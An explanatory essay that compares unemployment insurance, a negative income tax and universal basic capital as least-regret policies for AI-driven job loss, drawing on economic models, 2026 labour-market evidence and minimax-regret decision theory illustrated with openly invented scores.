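# Least-regret economic policies for job loss from advanced AI: unemployment insurance, negative income tax and universal basic capital compared

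## How AI could cost people their jobs, and three scenarios for how far it goes

Least-regret policies for job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) are measures that would work tolerably well whether AI causes a brief rise in unemployment, years of disruption, or an economy that keeps growing while most people's pay shrinks. Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows which of these will happen, because a benefits system takes years to build. A policy that suits one scenario can be useless or ruinously expensive in another.

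Most proposals draw on four instruments. Unemployment insurance pays workers who lose their jobs part of their old wage for a limited time. A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum income through the tax system and shrinks the payment gradually as earnings rise. A universal basic income regularly pays everyone the same amount, without conditions. Universal basic capital gives everyone income-producing assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies.

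Unemployment insurance replaces lost wages, so it only helps people who had a job and lost it. A negative income tax or a basic income guarantees everyone a minimum income, whatever their reason for needing it. Universal basic capital gives people ownership of assets, so they receive part of the economy's profits directly. Insurance is most of what people need if AI only leaves them with a few months between jobs, but it doesn't help much if most people stop getting most of their income from wages.

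### How AI takes over work, and how work comes back

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new technology usually takes over only some of those tasks at first, and its effect on employment depends on what happens next.

Suppose a call centre has 100 agents and AI takes over 40% of their work. The same calls now need only 60 people. But each call is cheaper to answer, so companies that used to offer customers only a web page may add a telephone line. If the volume of calls grows by two thirds, all 100 agents have work again. If it grows by a fifth, only 72 do. In this example, job losses depend as much on how strongly customers respond to lower prices as on what the AI can do.

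Other jobs appear outside the call centre. Customers who pay less for support spend the difference on something else, and whoever sells it may need staff. Firms also create new tasks, such as checking the AI's answers and deciding which callers it shouldn't handle. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) also describes AI replacing workers whose tasks it can automate while higher productivity raises demand for labour, and treats the net effect as still uncertain.

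Even when the gains make up for the losses in total, they often go to people other than those who lose out. A call-centre agent in Ohio may be unable to take a new job in Seattle, or may find work nearby at two thirds of her old pay. That mismatch is much of the reason to have any policy.

### When the losses can last

In earlier waves of automation, each machine could do only a narrow range of tasks. A power loom could not do the new work that cheap cloth created, so people did it. The reassuring story depends on this, because extra demand raises wages only if it is for something people still do better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can do the new tasks too, the extra demand leads to more use of AI rather than more work for people.

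Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, puts the point into two lines of algebra. For the industrial age he writes

Y = A · F(K, L)

where Y is output, A the state of technology, K capital such as machines and buildings, and L human labour. Capital can pile up, while the number of workers grows slowly. Labour is therefore the bottleneck, and its value has risen along with output, about twenty-fold in the advanced countries since the Industrial Revolution. Korinek then imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does intellectual work at or above the human level across the board, and with robots to match:

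Y = A · F(K, L + M)

Here M stands for the AI systems and robots. The plus sign means that machine work now adds directly to human work, so a unit of either is worth the same to an employer. Firms can also build more machines whenever doing so is profitable. If people and machines each supply 100 units of work, people receive half of what the economy pays for work. If machines supply 900 units and people still supply 100, people receive a tenth.

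Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar end point with a model in which wages converge on the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If an hour of an accountant's work takes $5 of computing, employers have little reason to pay an accountant $6 for it. People may keep some work, but only work that growth does not depend on, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

Both results depend on strong assumptions. Korinek assumes that AGI arrives and that robots able to do any physical work follow soon after. If machines can't do some essential work, on building sites for example, the people who can do it become scarcer relative to everything else, and their pay may rise, possibly a lot. But pay can fall well before machines can do everything if automation outruns investment, because displaced workers then crowd into the remaining tasks faster than new equipment makes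 those tasks more productive. Whether displacement permanently outweighs the forces that raise pay therefore depends on whether any essential work will always need people and on how fast machines take over the rest, neither of which anyone can measure yet.

### Mild, moderate and decoupling

This uncertainty makes it sensible to plan for several scenarios. In the mild scenario, AI causes short spells of unemployment and most displaced workers find comparable work. In the moderate scenario, job losses and wage cuts are large and last for years, but most people still rely mainly on work for income. In the decoupling scenario, output keeps growing while wages and employment fall, so most income goes to owners of capital. In all three, displacement includes losing the chance of a job as well as losing an existing one.

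Statistics offices already publish most of the figures needed to tell the three scenarios apart. In the table, participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest is the capital share.

| What to look at | Mild | Moderate | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment spells | Weeks or a few months | Often a year or more | Many people never get back to comparable work |
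| Wages | Displaced workers soon earn about what they did before | Deep cuts that last for years, mostly for displaced workers | Total pay falls while output grows |
| Participation | Steady | Falls in the worst-hit trades and places | Falls broadly and goes on falling |
| Labour share | Roughly stable | Lower, though wages remain most people's main income | Low enough that most income goes to capital |

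Labor force participation deserves more attention than it usually gets. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall during a decoupling if enough of them stop looking. The three scenarios might also be hard to tell apart in their first months.

The labour share is also easy to misread, because it can fall while total wages rise. In an economy with an output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If output doubles to 200 while the labour share falls to 25%, workers receive 50 and owners receive 150. Total wages are then a sixth lower, and capital income has almost quadrupled. If the labour share fell only to 40%, workers would receive 80, a third more than at the start. The break-even point is a labour share of 30%, which keeps total wages at 60. A falling labour share is therefore necessary for decoupling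 but not sufficient, because the share has to fall by a larger factor than output rises.

The example also shows why decoupling is a problem of distribution rather than aggregate poverty. The extra 100 of output could cover the workers' loss of 10 ten times over. But no market mechanism transfers that gain to them, and a government that relies on taxing wages would have less revenue to redistribute.

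Other papers divide the scenarios differently. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, uses a range from mild "frictional" shocks to a theoretical limit in which the economy no longer needs human labour. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, base their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios on how much work AI does by 2030. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats the competing forecasts as near-, medium- and long-term stages of a single transition, and says these stages may overlap across sectors.

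If the three scenarios are successive stages, a country will eventually want remedies for all of them, and the debate is about which to adopt first. If they are alternatives, some of the preparation will be wasted.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By late 2026 there was a visible problem for people starting their careers in the United States, but no sign of mass layoffs across the economy.

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and sorted their occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

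Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, which is the study's headline figure. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they let more go, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

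The hiring gap looks real, at least among ADP's clients, but whether AI caused it is disputed. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, part of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It also shrinks once they account for education, but if AI is good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a first job, as it may be, that adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices. They call their results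 descriptive. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing about an earlier version of the study, think it is wrong to attribute the gap to AI.

French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, the French central bank, find that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations have also fallen, as people with jobs stay in them, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

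Elsewhere, the evidence that AI is costing people jobs is weaker. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises, but that the overall fall in job advertisements mostly reflects a weak economy. Norway is perhaps the strongest counterexample. About 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable.

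The first layoffs attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, according to the French Treasury. In early 2026, the Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 French firms. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, and that firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

The US labour share is harder to interpret. It was declining slowly long before people used chatbots at work, so a further decline would not by itself point to AI. It would not necessarily mean decoupling either. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60%. If output grew by 5% while that share fell to 58%, total pay would still rise slightly.

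Together, these figures fit the mild scenario best. However, unemployment insurance replaces lost wages, so it doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job.

### Lower pay before lost jobs

Wages may also be a better place than employment to look first for AI's effects, as The Economics of Intelligence, a Google DeepMind project, implies. In a note on the project, Imas predicts that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment." The project consists of an essay by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, and a technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

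The technical paper shows how this could happen in a small example economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at coding and writing but good at getting people to work together. Firms need both coding and writing, so mixed teams do far better than coders on their own. Skilled people are scarce, and each coder or writer earns 4.15 and each coordinator 2.41, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1. Outside these firms, they could each get only 0.25.

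Now firms get access to an AI about as capable as the average person working alone. Human teams still outperform it, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. But firms can run as many copies as they like, and the extra output pushes prices down to what it costs AI to produce. Pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and to 1.30 for coordinators, cuts of 30% and 46%. If the AI becomes better than every human at both tasks, the pay of coders and writers falls to 0.39. They keep working because that is still more than the 0.25 they would have without the job. The split between low pay and lost jobs therefore depends on what people can live on without the job, which policy can influence.

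So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the adjustment in payroll data on employment and not in base pay, the reverse of what Imas expects. This could be partly because base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, and payroll records don't show what happened to a graduate who took a worse job elsewhere. The model also assumes that wages adjust freely, whereas real employers dislike cutting pay and may prefer to stop hiring. Still, the prediction that wages will adjust first comes from a model, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts.

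Their model can also produce a sudden collapse in specialist employment. When the value of what people can get outside these firms is raised from 0.25 to 1, the result depends on how AI improves. If AI gets steadily better at coding and writing within a firm that mixes people and AI, the firm gradually sheds all its specialists. If AI copies get better at coordinating with one another, all twelve specialists keep working until AI-only firms become cheaper than firms made up of people. Specialist employment then falls from twelve to zero in one step, with no earlier decline to warn of it.

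Speed was also the main worry in tabletop games at RAND, an American research institute. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games, held from April 2025 to May 2026, in which people from government, business and civil society played through economic crises caused by AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs very quickly and that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. The games cannot show how likely such rapid job losses are, but they are better evidence about the safety nets, since many of the players might have to rely on them in a crisis.

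## What "least regret" means as a rule for choosing policy

If nobody can say how likely a sudden loss of jobs is, a government can either guess the probability or use a rule that doesn't require one, such as minimax regret, the formal version of "least regret".

The regret of a policy in a scenario is the gap between how it turns out there and how the best available policy would have turned out. If W(p, s) is the score of policy p in scenario s, then

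regret of p in s = (highest score of any available policy in s) − W(p, s)

To apply the rule, a government finds each policy's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the policy for which that number is smallest.

The rule grew out of the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied in the 1940s how to act without probabilities. Wald judged an action by the worst result it could lead to. Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's main book in 1951, judged it by how far it could fall short of the best action in the same circumstances. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage took almost no credit for the change because he had at first thought it was what Wald meant. He also disliked the word "regret" because he found it too emotional and thought it might suggest that people always learn how much they lost by their mistake. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) also credits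 Niehans, who wrote in 1948. Regret has since become the mainstream measure of loss in theoretical research on policy choice, according to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of the field.

### An example with invented scores

The scores below are invented. Each is meant to reflect both a policy's cost and how well it protects people, and higher is better. The figures in brackets are regrets.

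| Policy | Mild | Moderate | Decoupling | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance (UI) | 90 (0) | 70 (5) | 20 (65) | 65 |
| Negative income tax (NIT) | 80 (10) | 75 (0) | 65 (20) | 20 |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | 60 (30) | 60 (15) | 85 (0) | 30 |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | 50 (40) | 60 (15) | 75 (10) | 40 |

If decoupling happens, a government that relied on UI scores 20 when it could have scored 85 with UBC, so its regret is 65. The NIT is the best policy in only one scenario, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best, so it is the minimax-regret choice.

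We can eliminate UBI before choosing a decision rule, since UBC does at least as well in every scenario and better in two. Decision theorists agree on rejecting such "dominated" options, as the economist Charles Manski explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Choosing among the remaining options is harder. UBI's elimination here results from the invented numbers, and 11 more points in the mild scenario would be enough to keep it in the comparison.

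### Expected value and maximin

The usual alternative is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. If the probabilities are 0.7 for mild, 0.2 for moderate and 0.1 for decoupling, UI's expected value is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 79. The NIT's is 77.5, so UI is the better choice under this rule.

This is a sensible way to choose if the probabilities are reliable. But raising the probability of decoupling from 10% to 13%, and lowering that of the mild scenario by the same amount, puts the NIT narrowly ahead. No forecaster can tell a 10% chance of decoupling from a 13% chance. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski 2026) describes minimax regret and maximin as the two prominent rules for cases like this, where people can't credibly assign probabilities to what they don't know.

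Under Wald's maximin rule, a government chooses the policy whose worst score is highest. With the scores in the table, that is also the NIT, whose worst score is 65, against 60 for UBC. But if a decoupling also brought a political crisis that took 20 points off every policy's score in that scenario, the gaps between the policies would stay the same, and so would the regrets. The NIT's worst score, however, would fall to 45 while UBC's stayed at 60, so a government using maximin would switch to UBC because of a crisis that neither policy affects.

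Under maximin, one disastrous scenario can determine which policy is chosen, even when the choice makes almost no difference to the disaster. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) give this as a main reason for planners to prefer minimax regret. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than when they minimised the worst cost (0.343).

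Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage imagines someone with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit, an injury means a loss of 10, and using a sound ladder means a gain of 1. Someone who cares only about the worst result will throw the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) reaches a similar result for a choice between a familiar policy and an untried one. Under maximin the planner keeps the familiar policy whatever the evidence, while under minimax regret the evidence can change the choice. This contrast may not hold everywhere, since Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, recounts an argument by Parmigiani that minimax regret has the same flaw.

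### The looser vocabulary

Some planners calculate regrets. Zachary's *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) studies how Great Britain used the method to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead. More often, people use "least regret" loosely to mean a policy that does acceptably in every scenario. The phrase also appears in the debate on AI and jobs, in Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI*.

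Related terms are used just as loosely. Taken literally, a "no-regret" policy would have zero regret in every scenario, and no policy in the table comes close. People usually make the much weaker claim that the policy is worth having whatever happens. A policy can meet that standard by doing some good in every scenario and still be far worse than the alternative. "Low-regret", as in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025), is a more modest term. A "robust" policy is one that performs well enough across many possible futures, so whether a policy qualifies depends on the standard of performance chosen.

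### Waiting for a trigger

So far the government has had to choose one policy and keep it. Suppose it could instead keep UI for now and introduce an NIT if a trigger is met, such as labour force participation falling below a set level. American unemployment insurance already has triggers that lengthen benefits when unemployment is high.

The invented scores for this staged policy are 88, 74 and 70. It scores two points below plain UI in the mild scenario because the government pays to prepare a system it never uses. In a decoupling it scores slightly higher than an NIT adopted today, assuming a government can set the guarantee at a better level once it has seen the losses arrive. Its regrets are 2, 1 and 15, and its largest regret is smaller than the NIT's.

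The staged policy's lead depends heavily on the assumption that the government learns from waiting. If it learned nothing, and the staged policy scored 65 in a decoupling, the policy's largest regret would be 20, the same as the NIT's. The eight points it gains over the NIT in the mild scenario wouldn't break the tie, because the rule counts only the largest regret.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Savage uses three coins to show how even a little information can reduce the worst case. Two of the coins are pennies and one is a dime, or the other way round. Someone has to guess which kind the odd coin is and pays 8 for a wrong guess. Without looking, the best they can guarantee is an average loss of 4, by guessing at random with equal odds. If they pay 1 to look at one of the three coins at random and then guess the opposite kind,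 the average loss falls to 3⅔. Savage thought the rule's appeal depended on cheap observations like this, because they can make the worst loss small even when the stakes are large. Employment statistics cost little compared with a national income guarantee.

But the information has to arrive in time. If the trigger fires late and the staged policy's score in a decoupling drops to 40, its largest regret is 45, which is worse than for the NIT, UBC or even UBI. Any delay that lowers that score by more than five points puts the staged policy behind the NIT. The delay matters much less to a planner who maximizes expected value using the earlier probabilities. Even with a late trigger, the staged policy averages 80.4, ahead of UI at 79, because the delay lowers its score only in a scenario with a one-in-ten chance.

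Several delays can add up. Statistics come out late, a cautious government waits for a few bad readings before it acts, and officials then have to find and pay people who may never have filed a tax return. In a sudden collapse like the one Imas and colleagues model, a trigger tied to employment would start payments only after the jobs had gone. The obvious remedy is to pass the law and build the payment system in advance, so that payments can begin as soon as the trigger is met.

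In this example, a trigger that fires too easily does less harm than one that fires too late. If it brings in an NIT during the mild scenario, the policy scores about 80, for a regret of 10, compared with 45 for the late trigger. On these numbers, a government worried about regret should accept a fair number of false alarms, though it may find an unnecessary NIT hard to repeal once people have planned their lives around it.

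UI leaves the other policies open, whereas a government that has given everyone shares can't easily take them back. That favours starting with UI, but the effects of waiting can be irreversible too. Graduates who miss the first years of a career may never catch up, and a capital fund that starts late has less time to grow. It is hard to show these effects in a single table. Anderson and Zachary treat the choice as one decision at one moment, but acknowledge that planners also need to ask which later options it opens or closes. A plan that looked right at the start may also no longer look right when the time comes to carry it out. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) works out the conditions for a version of minimax regret that avoids this problem.

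A government can also limit its worst case by mixing policies. Manski considers a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better and can give each to part of the population. Under minimax regret, the planner uses both, in proportions that balance the two possible mistakes. If the table's scores blended in proportion, a programme that is three quarters NIT and one quarter UBC would score 75, 71.25 and 70. Its largest regret would be 15, the same as for the staged policy, but it wouldn't depend on a trigger working correctly. Running two schemes costs more than running one, so the actual regret would probably be somewhat higher.

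### When the list of options changes the answer

Suppose we keep the original four policies and add a fifth that scores 0, 0 and 120, perhaps because it puts every spare dollar into AI companies and leaves the unemployed with nothing in the meantime. Nobody would pick it, but it raises the best score in a decoupling from 85 to 120. That adds 35 points to the regret of each original policy in that scenario, and the minimax-regret choice moves from the NIT to UBC.

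The table gives each policy's largest regret for several lists.

| Policy | Original four | Without UI | With an option scoring 0, 0, 120 | With an option scoring 150, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI | 65 | – | 100 | 65 |
| NIT | 20 | 20 | 55 | 70 |
| UBC | 30 | 20 | 35 | 90 |
| UBI | 40 | 30 | 45 | 100 |
| Added option | – | – | 90 | 85 |
| Choice | NIT | NIT and UBC tie | UBC | UI |

The column without UI is perhaps the most troubling, because none of its options is absurd. The NIT beats UBC on the original list only because UI is also on it. Without UI, the two tie, although neither has changed.

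The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. They worry that firms competing for public contracts could rig the result this way. Advocates of a social policy could do the same by proposing a spectacular but unworkable plan. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one gives extreme scores less influence but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the invented example, adding the option that scores 0, 0 and 120 still moves the choice from the NIT to UBC.

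Savage partly answered this objection in his 1951 review by treating the rule as a compromise for a group whose members disagree about what is likely. A new option can reasonably change a compromise, even if the group doesn't adopt it, because some members may have wanted it. Manski argues in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) that breaking an axiom matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated, so changing the list of options can't lead the planner to a plainly bad choice.

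That is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't settle the choice between the NIT and UBC, since neither dominates the other. If some policy could deliver 120 in a decoupling, the government should know that the NIT's 65 is a worse result than it first appeared. If no one could build or enact such a policy, it doesn't belong on the list. A government that uses the rule should therefore agree on which policies are feasible before calculating the scores.

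### When a remote scenario decides

Minimax regret gives decoupling as much weight as the mild scenario, even though decoupling may be very unlikely. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects that the method doesn't distinguish likely scenarios from unlikely ones, and calls the case for using it weak. Savage saw the problem too. If a follower of the rule had been offered an even-money bet in the 1950s that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970, they would have tossed a coin to decide whether to accept, while almost anyone else would have bet against it.

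The table is sensitive in the same way. Without the decoupling column, UI wins, with a largest regret of 5 against 10 for the NIT. Removing the moderate column changes nothing, because no policy has its largest regret there. Zachary proves a similar general result for decisions about how much of something to provide. If the cost curves have the usual bowl shape, two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and the others make no difference unless one of them becomes more extreme. People who avoid arguing about probabilities may therefore end up arguing about which scenarios to include, which is no easier.

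Savage thought the rule reasonable when the chosen option's worst loss is small compared with what serious alternatives could lose in situations that aren't "nearly incredible". If decoupling is at least believable, the NIT meets this condition when compared with UI, since its largest regret is 20 and UI's is 65. Manski likewise wants the list of possible states to rest on plausible theory and available data. He claims only that a choice made this way is reasonable, not that it is optimal.

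A government can also choose a policy using rough probabilities. Suppose people agree that decoupling has a 5% to 30% chance and the moderate scenario a 20% chance. The government can then calculate each policy's average regret at the chance of decoupling in that range that is least favourable to the policy. The result is 11 for the NIT, 20.5 for UI, 25.5 for UBC and 33.5 for UBI, so the NIT again has the lowest regret. But UI would have the lowest if everyone agreed that the chance of decoupling was at most 10%, so it is more useful to debate how likely decoupling is than whether to include it in the list of scenarios.

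DeCanio and colleagues used the regret approach to compare climate policies in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), without settling which climate model is right or how much weight to give future generations. Their analysis pointed to a discount rate of 2% a year, which is fairly low and so gives the future a good deal of weight. The method can therefore produce a definite recommendation, but they had established computer models to supply the outcomes, and nobody has equally good models of how AGI will affect wages.

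Researchers at RAND use a different approach called robust decision making. Lempert (2019) argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous when the world is changing fast. Analysts instead test each strategy against a very large number of plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. RAND uses the method for problems such as water planning, where people don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences and how likely those consequences are. Analysts can use the results to improve a policy as well as to choose one. For instance, if UI fails whenever most of the people in trouble have never had a job, its designers know to address that gap.

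RAND's method often comes with a norm for making the final choice, which is to pick an option that does well enough across the range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this norm is attractive only because people implicitly treat some futures as more probable than others, and whether settling for "well enough" is justified when a better option might be available.

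In the table, if "well enough" means at least 60 in every scenario, the NIT and UBC both qualify, and adding an absurd option doesn't change that. If the minimum is 65, only the NIT qualifies, and at 70 none of the original four options does. The rule no longer depends on the list of options, but whoever sets the minimum can decide the result.

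## Unemployment insurance and its extensions

The United States has run unemployment insurance (UI) since the 1930s, so it is the policy the government could use soonest if AI began to put many people out of work. The federal government sets the framework, and each state decides most of the details, including how much to pay and for how long. People who lose identical jobs in different states can therefore receive very different amounts.

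### Who is covered and who pays

To qualify for unemployment insurance, workers generally must have earned enough over about 12 months and lost their job through no fault of their own. They must also keep looking for work.

Employers fund the system through payroll taxes. The federal tax is normally 0.6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, or $42, and goes mainly towards administration, loans to states and benefit extensions. State payroll taxes pay for ordinary benefits. States try to build up a balance in good years and borrow from the federal government if the balance runs out.

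An employer's state tax rate rises when its former workers claim benefits, which gives it a reason to avoid layoffs. But the rate is capped, so companies that lay off many people may not bear the full cost, as AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) points out. And a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave pays no extra tax. Since the employment gap among young Americans comes mainly from reduced hiring, the tax does little to discourage the main way employers seem to be cutting jobs so far.

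### From layoff to the last payment

A payroll clerk who earned $60,000 a year, or $1,154 a week, files a claim after her layoff. The state checks her earnings record and asks her employer why she left. In most states she waits a week without benefits. From then on she regularly reports that she is still unemployed and looking for work.

Many states set the weekly benefit at roughly half the old wage, up to a cap. One common formula divides earnings in the worker's best quarter by 26. The clerk earned $15,000 a quarter, so she gets $577 a week if the cap is high enough. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Massachusetts pays for up to 30. Florida pays for only 12 and caps the benefit at $275 a week.

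| Where she lives | Weekly benefit | Share of old pay | Longest duration | Most she can receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state paying half her wage for the usual period | $577 | 50% | 26 weeks | $15,000 |
| Massachusetts | $577 | 50% | 30 weeks | $17,300 |
| Florida | $275 | 24% | 12 weeks | $3,300 |

The clerk's health insurance may cost more than she expects. Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme, because a worker who keeps her old employer's plan has to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as her own. The health research organisation KFF put the average family premium at about $27,000 in 2025, or $2,250 a month. Even in Massachusetts, her benefits are only about $2,500 a month before tax.

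If a worker still has no job when the benefits end, her income drops abruptly. Economists Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to show that spending fell by about 12% at that point, although the end date was predictable. Many recipients ran out of benefits in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09 even though Congress had extended them, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth.

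Equitable Growth cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible for unemployment insurance did not apply. Some misunderstood the rules, and others gave up on a complicated application. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of jobless workers receiving benefits is close to a record low, partly because several states have cut the number of weeks they pay them.

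### Extensions in a downturn

Extended Benefits, a federal-state programme created in 1970, adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits when unemployment in a state is high. The basic trigger requires the share of insured workers claiming benefits to average at least 5% over 13 weeks and to be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must be at least 6.5% over three months and at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

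Both triggers suit a sudden recession better than a long disruption. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 4% to 7% and stays there. Under the second trigger, the extension can continue through the second year, because 7% is still well above the 4% of two years before. In the third year, the comparison is with 7%, so the extension ends even though jobs are no easier to find. The first trigger also counts only people who claim benefits, so it misses unemployed graduates who have never had a job.

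In practice, Congress has provided most expansions of unemployment insurance (UI), passing temporary ones nine times. UI is therefore automatic in an ordinary year but depends much more on new legislation in the years when the most people need it.

### How generous should benefits be?

Unemployment benefits protect people's living standards when they lose their pay, but they also let people take longer to find a job. Economists usually start from a condition that Martin Baily derived in 1978 and Raj Chetty generalised in 2006, under which the government should raise benefits until the gain from a little more protection equals the cost of the extra time out of work it causes.

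In a simple model, the condition is

[v′(c_u) − v′(c_e)] / v′(c_e) = ε / (1 − D)

c_u and c_e are what people consume when unemployed and employed, and v′ is how much an extra dollar of consumption is worth to them. The left side is how much more a dollar is worth to someone without a job than to someone with one. On the right side, ε is the percentage rise in time spent unemployed when benefits rise by 1%, and D is the share of time that people are unemployed. If ε is 0.5 and D is 5%, the right side is 0.53. Giving the unemployed one more dollar costs people in work $1.53 rather than $1, because some recipients stay on benefits longer and pay less tax. Raising benefits is therefore justified only if the extra dollar is worth at least 53% more to someone who is unemployed than to someone who is employed.

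We can estimate the left side by multiplying the fall in consumption after a job loss by γ, a measure of how much people dislike such a fall. Jonathan Gruber found in 1997 that food spending would fall by about 22% without UI, and that each 10-percentage-point increase in the replacement rate (benefits as a share of the old wage) reduced the fall by 2.65 points. With γ at 4 and ε at 0.5, these figures imply that the best replacement rate is about 34%. If ε is 0.2, it rises to 64%. If ε is 0.5 but γ is only 2, it is zero. The formula helps show what the disagreement is about, but settling it would require much better estimates of both γ and ε.

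The evidence suggests that longer benefits modestly lengthen unemployment. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that an extra week of available benefits kept American recipients out of work for another 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. At that rate, a 13-week extension would add two to three weeks to the average spell. In Germany, where older workers qualify for longer benefits, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender compared people just above and below the age limits. Each added month of benefits kept recipients out of work for only a few extra days. The effect was no larger in recessions, when many more people used up their benefits.

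A longer job search isn't always harmful. Chetty estimated in 2008 that about 60% of the effect of American unemployment benefits on search time came from giving people cash they badly needed, and the rest from weakening their reason to take a job. Part of his evidence was that severance pay also lengthened the search, even though workers keep it however quickly they find a job.

It is less clear whether the extra time leads to better jobs. Equitable Growth cites American studies finding that it does, and points to North Carolina, where wages and job matches got worse after the state cut benefits in 2013. But the German researchers found that each extra month out of work lowered people's pay in their next job by about 0.8%.

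After a large AI shock, reduced job search would do the economy very little harm, because applicants would far outnumber vacancies. If 100 people applied for ten vacancies and 20 of them stopped, employers could still fill all ten. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, draws the same conclusion for a world where jobs are permanently scarce, and she considers the effects of generous support on work limited even now. Nobody has yet measured how UI performs for people displaced by AI, although Benjamin Hyman and von Wachter plan to do so for Californians in California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*.

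### The pay cut that comes afterwards

Workers with long careers at one company often lose more from lower earnings in later years than from the months without work. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employer before losing their jobs in mass layoffs during the early 1980s. Five or six years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. For the clerk, that would be a loss of $15,000 a year, equal to the total paid by the usual 26 weeks of benefits.

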